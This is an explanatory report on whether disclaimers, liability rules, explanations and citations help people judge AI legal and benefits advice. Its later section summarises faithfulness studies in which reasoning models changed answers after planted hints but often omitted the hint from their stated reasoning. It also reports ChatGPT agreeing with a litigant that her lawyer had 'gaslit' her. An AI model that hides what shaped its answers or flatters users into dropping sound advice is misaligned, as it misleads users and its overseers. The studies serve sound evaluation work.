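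The researchers think the students already gave the AI's advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it further. The students gave it about half the weight that people gave advisers in earlier experiments. A tenant with no legal training may be much more willing to follow a chatbot, so the result may not apply to the public. The result is also imprecise, because the data are compatible with the notice halving the odds of a changed diagnosis or more than doubling them. Since both diagnoses fitted each case, the trial could not show whether the notice helped students tell good advice from bad.

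In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler notice that only identifies the source of legal advice, much as the AI Act requires. They showed 100 UK residents 18 short problems about traffic, planning and property law, half with answers from ChatGPT and half with answers from lawyers. Half of the participants saw a label stating who had written each answer. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9.

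| Average confidence in acting on the advice (1 to 9) | AI's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Source hidden** | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| **Source shown** | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| **Source hidden, repeat with 78 new people** | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who did not know the source preferred the AI's advice to the lawyers', both in the original experiment and in the repeat. When people knew the source, the difference between the two ratings was not statistically significant. The label does not appear to have made people warier of AI, since the average rating for AI advice was slightly higher with the label than without it. The gap narrowed because the average rating for lawyers' advice rose more.

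People were rating what they would do in somebody else's case, and the researchers did not score the advice for accuracy. In the three examples printed in the paper, the AI also recommends a solicitor or other expert help, so some of the confidence may have been in seeking that help. The preference still matters, as one of those examples shows. The question gave the wrong name for a traffic law, and the lawyer worked out which Act the person probably meant, while the AI repeated the mistake and based its advice on it.

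### A disclaimer that helped on one task

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports the most encouraging result for a general disclaimer. The researchers recruited 400 Americans online, gave them two logic questions from the entrance test for US law schools, which need no knowledge of law, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and then answered again. The researchers deliberately chose advice that was often wrong, and paid a bonus for correct answers.

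About a quarter of the participants saw a disclaimer under every piece of advice. It began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and explained that the AI might not know the user's full situation. A control group of similar size saw the same advice without the disclaimer. The researchers then looked at the cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, because those were the only cases in which the person had to choose between the two.

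| Share of advice people followed | Without disclaimer | With disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| **Logic questions, good advice** | 66% | 71% |
| **Logic questions, bad advice** | 56% | 44% |
| **Estimates, good advice** | 80% | 74% |
| **Estimates, bad advice** | 61% | 53% |

For the estimates, the table counts people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it, and advice as good if following it would have improved their first guess.

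On the logic questions, people with the disclaimer followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. Bo and colleagues measure this by dividing the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice, so a score of 1 means they followed both equally often. The score rose from 1.17 to 1.62, a statistically significant improvement. On the estimates, people followed less advice of both kinds, and the score barely changed, from 1.32 to 1.38. Stricter and looser definitions of following the advice gave no significant improvement either.

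The disclaimer also had a useful effect on confidence. Across the experiment, people who wrongly followed or rejected advice on a logic question gained more confidence than people who chose correctly. But among those who saw the disclaimer and followed the AI, confidence rose less after bad advice than after good advice.

These gains are modest. People who saw the disclaimer still followed 44% of the bad advice on the logic questions, and their final answers were not significantly more accurate than the control group's. The researchers also tested highlighting uncertain words and withholding the final answer, so they made twelve comparisons of the main score across tasks and definitions. Only the disclaimer's result on the logic questions was significant, and one significant result in twelve could easily arise by chance.

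If the effect is real, it does not contradict BIT's finding. BIT asked whether people trusted AI, while Bo and colleagues recorded whether people changed their answers, and a warning can prompt someone to check an answer without changing their opinion of AI. The people in the American experiment had also worked on each question and committed to an answer before they saw any advice, so they could compare the advice with their own answer when the disclaimer asked them to verify it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rent increase may have no answer of their own to compare.

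The results on the two tasks may differ because people could check the advice on only one of them. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so someone who takes the disclaimer seriously can reread the passage and look for a flaw in the AI's argument. People estimating the number of jellybeans in a jar cannot count the ones hidden in the middle, so a warning can only make them discount the advice, whether it is good or bad. The researchers suggest that the results may instead differ because the advice on the estimates was longer and more detailed, which led some people to adopt it as a shortcut and others to ignore it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

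Claimants usually cannot answer a question about benefits through careful thought alone, as they might solve a logic puzzle. For example, whether a compensation payment counts towards a savings limit depends on a regulation they have not seen. An adviser can check the regulation, so the same disclaimer may be more useful to an adviser than to a claimant.

### Seeing the same warning every day

People tend to stop noticing a message they see repeatedly, which researchers call habituation. This could make a disclaimer less effective in daily use than in an experiment. Bo and colleagues raise this possibility, but neither their experiment nor the one with medical students was long enough to test it. Bo and colleagues' participants answered only four questions and typically finished in about ten minutes, and the medical students saw three cases.

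Todkar presents very weak evidence of habituation to disclaimers. The 52 participants, mostly men and mostly with a master's degree, rated how much disclaimers had influenced them. For texts about AI, a banner at the top scored 3.11 out of 5, and having no disclaimer scored 3.12. Todkar interprets the banner's low score as a sign that people had learned to ignore banners. A simpler explanation is that people cannot report this kind of influence accurately, since they gave a middling score even when there was no disclaimer.

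Even users whose attention never fades have a reason to ignore a constant warning, because it doesn't help them tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. If all 100 carry the same notice, an answer with the notice has a 20% chance of being wrong, the same as if there were no notice. Now suppose the developer can attach the notice to just 25 answers, of which 15 are wrong. An answer with the notice then has a 60% chance of being wrong, and an answer without it has a chance of less than 7%. The user has a good reason to check the 25 and much less reason to check the rest.

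### Warnings that name where a tool fails

To give selective warnings, a developer has to know which questions the tool handles badly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested what happens when users also know where an AI does badly, in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 online workers to detect fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone. Others received suggestions from a simulated AI, which the researchers described as 90% accurate. The rest received the same suggestions, plus a note on ten of the 30 items warning that the AI did badly on items of that type, such as a note that it was only 20% accurate on them.

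On the reviews and the birds, people who had both the AI and the notes were more accurate than people working alone, while people who had only the AI were not significantly better. That favours the notes, but the direct comparison between having and not having them showed no significant overall difference on any task. On the satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate without help, and neither the AI nor the notes improved on that. Blanchard and colleagues say the experiment showed that people detected errors better and relied on the AI more appropriately in all three tasks, which is more than these results support. But with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

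The notes helped most with two species of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. People who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. People who also saw the notes did not do worse, because they knew that the AI mixed up the two species and could look at the picture and decide for themselves.

On the reviews, by contrast, the notes did not significantly improve accuracy on the items they covered. They warned people that the AI did badly on very short reviews and on those with many exclamation marks. But people are poor at telling fake reviews from real ones. As with the jellybeans, the warning was of little use because they had no way to find the right answer themselves.

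Cabrera and colleagues recommend that such notes be short, cover only common or serious failures, and suggest what the user should do. A benefits office could find where its tool fails by testing it on a few hundred past claims with known outcomes and sorting the errors by topic. If the tool often missed exemptions from the savings limit, the office could attach a note to answers about savings. The note would need to include a phone number or a link to the list of exemptions, because a claimant told only that the tool is unreliable about savings still would not know whether to apply. The office would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model, since a new model may fail on different questions.

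## Does a disclaimer shift responsibility for wrong advice?

Even if few users act on a disclaimer, an organisation may cite it in its defence when someone sues over a wrong answer. It protects some organisations much better than others. A company selling tickets or software may get little protection from it, while a government department can often avoid responsibility for wrong guidance even without one.

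### Information and advice

American lawyers separate legal information, which describes the law in general, from legal advice, which applies the law to one person's facts and recommends what to do. Anyone may publish information, but with some exceptions only a licensed lawyer may give advice. Nobody has clearly defined the boundary. Bonardi and Branting recount in *Certifying Legal AI Assistants for Unrepresented Litigants* (2024) that an American Bar Association task force gave up on a national definition of legal practice in 2003 and left each state to write its own. In 2024, a task force of the New York State Bar Association resorted to the adage "You know it when you see it." In the United Kingdom, people generally need no licence to give legal advice, although immigration advice has its own licensing law.

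Suppose an American tenant who moved out on 1 March asks a chatbot on 10 April whether the landlord was allowed to keep the whole $1,200 deposit because of scuffed paint. Suppose also that state law gives landlords 30 days to return a deposit or send an itemised list of deductions, and that a tenant who receives neither can claim double the deposit. The 30 days start only once the tenant has moved out and given the landlord a new address in writing.

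An answer limited to information would include these rules, a note that landlords cannot charge for ordinary wear, and a link to the small claims form. The tenant would have to work out whether the landlord was late. An answer with advice would include the conclusion that the landlord missed the 31 March deadline and owes $2,400, and a letter to send that day.

The second answer is more useful if it is right, but it is wrong if the tenant never sent the new address, and the chatbot did not ask whether they had. It would still tell this tenant what this landlord owes if the developer added "this is not legal advice", and the first answer would not become advice if the developer left the notice off. Many answers fall between these two and are harder to classify, such as one that says a tenant who moved out on 1 March "would normally" be entitled to $2,400.

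A legislature can give a disclaimer more force. In *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology* (1999), a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer amounted to unlicensed legal practice. The program asked users questions and filled in legal forms, and it carried a warning that it could not provide information for their exact situation. Within months, Texas exempted software that clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeal court set the ruling aside. Lawmakers wrote that exemption with books, forms and 1990s software in mind, so it may not cover a chatbot that writes new advice for each user.

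### When a company's chatbot is wrong

Licensing laws decide who may give advice, but whether someone can recover money lost through a wrong answer is a separate question. The best-known ruling on it is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt flew, applied within the 90 days and sent a death certificate. Air Canada refused the refund, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

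Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

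Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. To win, a claimant must show that the other side owed them a duty of care and carelessly told them something untrue or misleading, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada's better argument was that Moffatt's reliance was unreasonable, since the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

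The decision mentions no warning on the chatbot. Air Canada referred to contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers could not consider whether they protected the airline. The ruling therefore leaves open whether the outcome would have been different if the chatbot had told Moffatt to confirm its answers. Decisions of a small-claims tribunal also do not bind other courts.

Older English cases about human advisers are a better guide to the effect of a notice. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked a client's bank about the client's finances, and the bank replied favourably but "without responsibility". The client failed and the agency lost money. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that careless advice could make an adviser liable, but that the disclaimer protected the bank. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage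 lender, and the buyer relied on the valuation despite a disclaimer. The chimney later collapsed. By then, a statute required such notices to be reasonable, and the Lords held that this one was not. Among other things, they considered whether the buyer could realistically have got advice elsewhere, given the cost and the time available.

A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer seems more like the house buyer than the advertising agency. But the buyer had paid for the valuation, while many people pay nothing for a chatbot. A court might decide that the developer of a free, general-purpose tool owed them no duty of care in the first place.

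### DoNotPay and the promise of a robot lawyer

Regulators can also act on a company's advertising promises without waiting for a customer to prove a loss. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, did this with DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", at one time charging $36 every two months. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company's website displayed praise that appeared to come from the *Los Angeles Times* but was written by a high-school student for a section of the newspaper's site open to young contributors.

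The FTC alleged that DoNotPay required only a short phrase describing the incident from an assault victim who wanted to sue. If the victim added questions or concerns, the chatbot gave the same irrelevant reply whatever they wrote, and the service then produced a half-page letter demanding money. The FTC also alleged that employees had not tested the accuracy of most of the legal features, and that the company had never hired a lawyer to do so. The State Bar of California had already accused DoNotPay of practicing law without a license in 2023. DoNotPay settled with the FTC without admitting or denying the allegations.

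The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to email people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement. For 20 years, the company may not advertise that a product works like a human lawyer or other professional, including a translator or interpreter, unless it has competent and reliable evidence. That evidence must come from tests or research that qualified people carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts.

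The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the FTC to make DoNotPay carry clear disclaimers about possible errors in its legal advice. The FTC declined (*In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, 2025), reasoning that the alleged deception lay in overstating what the service could do, and that the ban on unsupported claims already dealt with it. However, the order sets no standard for the advice itself, so DoNotPay could go on producing thin demand letters as long as it described them honestly.

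### Wrong guidance from a public body

In the United States, someone who relies on a government's own chatbot usually has less protection than an airline passenger. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder on a disability pension had asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him an outdated rule and form. He earned too much under the current rule and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover them, because the Constitution allows the government to pay out only money that Congress has authorised, and an official's mistake cannot create an entitlement. The government did not need a disclaimer to win. American courts are more willing to protect people prosecuted for doing what an official told them was lawful.

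British courts sometimes hold a public body to what it has said, under a doctrine called legitimate expectation. The leading test comes from *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents* (1990), in which investors had asked tax officials how they would treat certain bonds. The court ruled against the investors, and held that a person relying on an official statement must have disclosed all the relevant facts and that the statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification".

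That test is hard for a chatbot user to meet. A notice that answers may be wrong is arguably a relevant qualification, so a disclaimer could protect a department more than it would an airline. Few users will have told the chatbot everything that matters. A court will also not normally order a department to pay a benefit that the legislation does not allow. A claimant can complain to an ombudsman about misleading advice, but the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who covers UK government departments, can only recommend compensation, not order it.

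The loss is hardest to repair when a wrong answer stops someone from applying for a benefit. If an official chatbot tells a person that their savings are too high to qualify and they wait eight months before learning otherwise, how much money they recover will depend mainly on the benefit's backdating rules.

### Who pays for invented citations

Courts hold the person who signs a document responsible for its contents, even if a chatbot wrote it. Pham and Garcia (2025) find in *AI for Good* that judges have often been more lenient with self-represented people than with lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge penalised two lawyers who had cited invented cases and then produced fake opinions to support them. In *Anonymous v. New York City Department of Education* (2024), another judge in the same court declined to punish a self-represented plaintiff for citing invented cases but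 warned against doing it again.

The leniency has limits. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), the Missouri Court of Appeals found that only two of the 24 case citations in a self-represented man's brief were genuine. He said he had hired an online consultant who claimed to be a lawyer, and that he had not known the consultant would use AI. The court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards the other side's legal costs.

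A litigant who escapes a penalty has still wasted their argument on cases that do not exist. The opposing side pays lawyers to search for those cases and often never gets the money back. No court in these lawsuits made an AI developer pay anything.

The insurer Nippon Life (2026) is suing OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, accusing it of practising law without a licence, interfering with a contract and abuse of process. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed prevented her from reopening it. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT agreed that she had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings across two lawsuits, which contained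 one invented citation. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* on the legal-industry site Legal.io.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court in Chicago to dismiss the case. It argues that people who misuse ChatGPT are responsible for what they file, and that a system that predicts text cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims require. Nippon answers that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools. The case was still pending in October 2026. Kalish points out that Nippon relies on an Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services seems to fit better. If Nippon loses on that point, the ruling may have little bearing on chatbots in general.

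A disclaimer is a weak defense in this lawsuit because Nippon never used the chatbot or accepted its terms. If Dela Torre sued, OpenAI could argue that its product had warned her to check important answers and that her own lawyer had already given her correct advice. A win for Nippon would therefore not establish that users can recover their losses.

### New York's chatbot bill

A proposed New York law, Senate Bill S7263, would impose liability for damage caused by a chatbot "impersonating" licensed professionals such as lawyers, doctors and engineers. Its sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that New York already punishes people who pretend to hold a licence and that the same standard should apply to chatbots.

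According to the law firm Dechert's April 2026 summary, the bill covers more than impersonation. It would bar a chatbot from giving any substantive response, information or advice that licensing laws reserve for professionals. On a literal reading, a chatbot that told the tenant the landlord owed $2,400 would break the rule even if it clearly said it was not a lawyer. The company running it would have to give conspicuous notice that users were dealing with AI, but the notice would not remove its liability. Users could sue for their actual losses, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful. The Senate has amended the bill, so the current wording may differ from Dechert's summary.

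The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026), a memo from an employers' group, supports stopping fraudulent impersonation but opposes the bill because it also covers substantive answers. The bill has not become law, and LegiScan's *NY S07263*, a bill-tracking page, lists its last action as a move to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026. If it does not pass before the legislature's two-year term ends at the end of December, supporters would have to introduce it again.

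### Should tools be allowed to give advice?

The case for licensing is that people who need advice can seldom judge it. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), as Kalish recounts, the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept a document signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, and described the rule as protection against the "mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". A disclaimer is a poor substitute because it leaves the client to judge the advice. Lawyers also had their own interest in licensing, since they faced competition from companies that did legal work when Illinois passed its 1917 ban.

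Glesner Fines (2025), in *AI, UPL, & A2J*, argues for relaxing the rules on the unauthorised practice of law (UPL) to improve access to justice (A2J). She cites a 2022 finding that low-income Americans get little or no legal help with 92% of their civil legal problems, so most of them could not realistically turn to a lawyer instead of a chatbot. She would let people without a law licence help others use document-writing tools that lawyers and technologists built together. She also doubts that regulators could stop the public from using general chatbots.

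The rules probably restrain careful providers most. Pham and Garcia propose apps to help immigrants prepare for interviews and understand their rights, but rule out apps that give legal advice. Escher and colleagues found that general-purpose chatbots do give legal advice. A tenant may therefore get a vague answer from a legal charity's tool and a confident one from a product that nobody has tested on housing law. The vague answer is also a problem, because the tenant needed help applying the 30-day rule and is left to do it alone.

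But bad advice can leave someone worse off than no help. Dela Torre had correct advice before she turned to ChatGPT, and according to Nippon, the chatbot's answers led her to reject it. A tenant who does nothing about a deposit loses at most $1,200, while one who sues on bad advice may also lose court fees.

Bonardi and Branting propose a middle course, in which regulators would exempt tools that reach a set accuracy on public test questions. Regulators would certify each function separately, so a tool might qualify to explain deposit rules but not to draft a court claim. Exemption would then depend on performance rather than wording. The tests would have to include incomplete questions, though, because a tool could score perfectly on questions that supply every fact and still fail a tenant who did not think to mention a forwarding address.

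Some regulators have tried sandboxes, experiments that let approved providers operate outside the usual rules while reporting the results. The Utah Supreme Court opened one for legal services in 2020. Its published reports record few complaints of harm among tens of thousands of services. This suggests that obvious failures were rare, but clients who never learn of a missed exemption will not complain about it. Most of the services involved lawyers or trained staff, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots that advise people on their own. Having lawyers check a random sample of a tool's answers against the full facts of each case would provide better evidence.

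## Do explanations and cited sources help people spot wrong answers?

People who cannot judge an answer may still be able to judge the reasons for it. The evidence suggests that sources help more than explanations do. In the most relevant experiment, written explanations led people to accept more of an AI's answers, both right and wrong, while links to sources led them to accept fewer wrong ones. But those links went to accurate pages about simple facts, whereas a legal citation may lead to a real statute that does not support the answer or that the reader cannot interpret.

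### One wrong answer, explained three ways

Suppose a benefit is closed to anyone with savings above £16,000, but compensation for a criminal injury does not count towards the limit. A claimant has £18,000 in the bank, including £5,000 of this compensation. They ask an online tool whether they can claim, giving only the total and adding that a neighbour told them not to bother. The tool answers that they do not qualify, but they do, because only £13,000 counts. The kind of explanation they get determines what they can find out about the mistake.

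| Explanation | What the claimant sees | What they can check | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule path** from a rule-based calculator | Savings £18,000, exempt payments £0, counted savings £18,000, limit £16,000, not eligible | Each figure, including the £0 | Whether the programmers encoded the law correctly |
| **Citation** to a retrieved passage | The savings limit is £16,000, with a link to official guidance | Whether the page exists, is current and gives that limit | An exemption on a page the tool did not retrieve |
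| **Language model's own account** | Your savings are above the limit, so you do not qualify | The arithmetic and the logic | Whether the neighbour's remark affected the answer |

The rule path records the calculation itself, so it accurately shows how the calculator reached its result. The £0 also gives the claimant a reason to ask what an exempt payment is. But if the programmers had forgotten the exemption, the path would not include that line, and every step would still look right.

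The citation lets the claimant compare the answer with a text that the tool did not write. Here the comparison would wrongly reassure them, because the page does give £16,000 as the limit. The model's own explanation gives them the least to check. The model generates it the same way it generates the answer, so it may justify the conclusion without describing how the model reached it.

Developers can sometimes give a language model something like a rule path. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a short program, and a computer runs it to get the answer. The program then shows how the answer was reached. This could work for a savings limit, but not for whether a landlord acted reasonably, which nobody can reduce to code.

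Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how coherent and understandable it seems, faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model did, and utility is whether it helps someone reach their goal. The thesis covers explanations in the form of highlighted input words, reasons in ordinary prose and step-by-step reasoning, and concludes that no single form or measure is enough for every task. The claimant's explanation might be plausible and still have no utility, because it would not lead the claimant to mention the compensation.

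### Does stated reasoning reveal what shaped the answer?

Nobody can directly observe what caused a model's answer, so researchers test whether its explanation reflects the real causes by planting a cue that may change the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. The method dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that planted cues changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

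Young put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong option. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that option, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When the answer switched to the hinted option, the hint was very probably the cause. Young then used a separate model to judge whether the written reasoning mentioned relying on the hint.

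The answers switched 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. By type of hint, the rate was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. A chatbot's reasoning might well leave out a neighbour's remark, which is more like the professor's opinion than a stolen answer key.

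How often models acknowledge the hints that influenced their answers depends heavily on how researchers run the test. Young reports that in 2025 Chen and colleagues used subtler versions of the same hints and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and thinks the difference is due to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Young's overall rate also rose from 69.7% to 82.6% under a second scoring method, based partly on keywords. These tests show that stated reasoning often omits a real influence, but they don't measure how often this happens in a particular legal chatbot.

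Users often see only the final answer, which reveals less than the reasoning behind it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where the same models had chosen the hinted option, searching their output for words associated with each hint. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Part of the gap may arise because the reasoning is much longer than the answer, which makes a chance match more likely. Still, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, none of the 819 answers contained such a word, although the reasoning did in 93% of cases.

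Many legal tools give the model retrieved documents along with the question, and the influence of those documents may be harder to trace in the model's reasoning than the influence of the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, asked 15 models for opinions on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They planted clues to the user's views either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as emails. When an answer matched those views, the model's reasoning was less likely to include a decision to fit them if the clue came from the tool. This was true of every model, with differences of 8 to 77 percentage points.

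Telling models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably fix this. Gema and colleagues compared how often models failed to acknowledge influence from tool results and from user messages. With the instruction, the gap between the two narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models failed more often to acknowledge influence from the user's message. The clues concerned personal opinions, so a model might handle a retrieved benefits leaflet differently.

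Other tests alter the reasoning or the question. One requirement in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) is that changing the stated reasoning should change the answer. If a researcher edited the reasoning to say that only £13,000 of the claimant's savings counted, and the model still concluded that the claimant did not qualify, the stated reasoning could not have produced that conclusion.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it predicts what would change the answer. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. The program misleadingly labelled two of its inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts, so the labels had largely caused it.

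A claimant could try something similar by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning the neighbour. If the answer changed, the remark might have mattered, but one pair of answers is weak evidence because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Access to the model's internal activity does not yet solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues found that an AI agent with three tools for interpreting that activity predicted the effects of such edits to a conversation no better than an agent that had only the conversation. They also warn that success with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary questions. In earlier work by Hase and Potts, one method improved results by 35 percentage points in hint tests but by only 2 in a more general setting.

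Someone deciding whether to claim a benefit needs legally correct reasons, even if those reasons did not produce the model's answer. Faithfulness matters more when someone contests an official decision, because they need the actual reasons for it. The GDPR right to an explanation covers the procedure and principles actually applied, so an authority that gave only the model's own account might not satisfy it.

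### Citations that exist but do not support the claim

A citation gives the user something outside the model to check, but a real source may not support the claim it is cited for. Stanford University researchers drew attention to this problem in 2024 by testing legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. One vendor, LexisNexis, had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary of the work, reports that the researchers used more than 200 open-ended legal queries and that the tools made fewer errors than GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model.

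*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reported the 17 to 33% error rates that Williams cites for tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. An answer counted as an error if it misstated the law or a fact, or if it was "misgrounded", meaning that it described the law correctly but cited a source that does not support it (infoDOCKET, *New Findings AI on Trial*, 2024). Williams points out that these older figures cover a few products, tested at one time on one set of questions.

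*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a newer Stanford study, tested three research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in different US states. Westlaw AI, from Thomson Reuters, got 58% right and LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI got 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. STARA, which some of the same researchers had helped build, got 83%.

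One question was whether a state could deduct overpaid food aid from someone's unemployment benefit. Westlaw AI answered yes for Alaska and cited provisions on recovering food aid and on child support, none of which allowed the deduction. STARA made a similar mistake for Michigan, citing a law that only let the state share information with the federal department responsible for food aid. In both cases, a claimant who followed the citation would have found a real law on a closely related subject.

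A source can also contain a rule that no longer applies. When asked how Michigan calculates weekly benefits, STARA cited a formula that remains in the state's code but covers only benefit years that began before October 2000. The text includes that date, so a careful reader could catch the error without legal training.

Citations helped the researchers check the tools and correct the answer key, which lawyers at the US Department of Labor had spent more than six months compiling. STARA appeared to have wrongly answered yes 181 times, but when the researchers read the laws it cited, they found that it was right in 135 of those cases and the lawyers had missed the provision. Counting those answers as correct raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers did not recheck the commercial tools as fully, so those tools' scores are not directly comparable with the 92%, but only five of the 47 apparent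 Westlaw AI errors they examined were correct answers.

STARA also missed relevant laws 69 times, and in those cases there was no citation to follow. Citations therefore help people spot what Williams calls errors of commission much more than they help them spot omissions, such as the missing exemption for compensation.

A chatbot that works from memory is a worse source of citations than one that can look up documents. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without access to legal documents. On tasks that required recalling the right legal authority, 20 of the 21 gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time. Telling the models they could admit uncertainty prevented some confident fabrications but did not make the citations more accurate.

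Developers could use a second model to check citations before users see them, and the best models do this well in some tests. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court and asked whether the decision supported each claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The best models were about 97% accurate. They were better at detecting contradictions than missing support, and sometimes accepted unsupported claims even when given the full decision.

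Checking that a citation gives the right page is much harder than checking that it gives the right case. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) corrupted real citations and gave 14 model configurations the text of the page or case cited. They caught 93 to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page number was wrong, they caught only 37 to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83% in lawyers' briefs. They often missed these errors because the wrong page discussed the same topic. A missed error does not mean that the legal claim was false, since the correct page was in the same case, but a user who opened the cited page would not find support for the claim.

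Stricter checking also produced false alarms. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 4.1% of valid citations, while GPT-4o caught 60.6% and wrongly flagged 34.9%. In a related test, described in *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were about valid citations. Liu and colleagues add that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage. A claimant without one might be unable to check whether a warning was right.

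### What people did with explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when both explanations and sources are available. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

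Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers had prepared the replies in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and half of the answers were wrong. A reply could include a paragraph of supporting facts, three links to sources, both or neither, and each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

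| Share of participants who agreed with the AI | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's answer right** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| **AI's answer wrong** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised people's agreement with right answers by 11.0 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. Cited sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10.0 points. When replies had both an explanation and sources, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw the answer alone.

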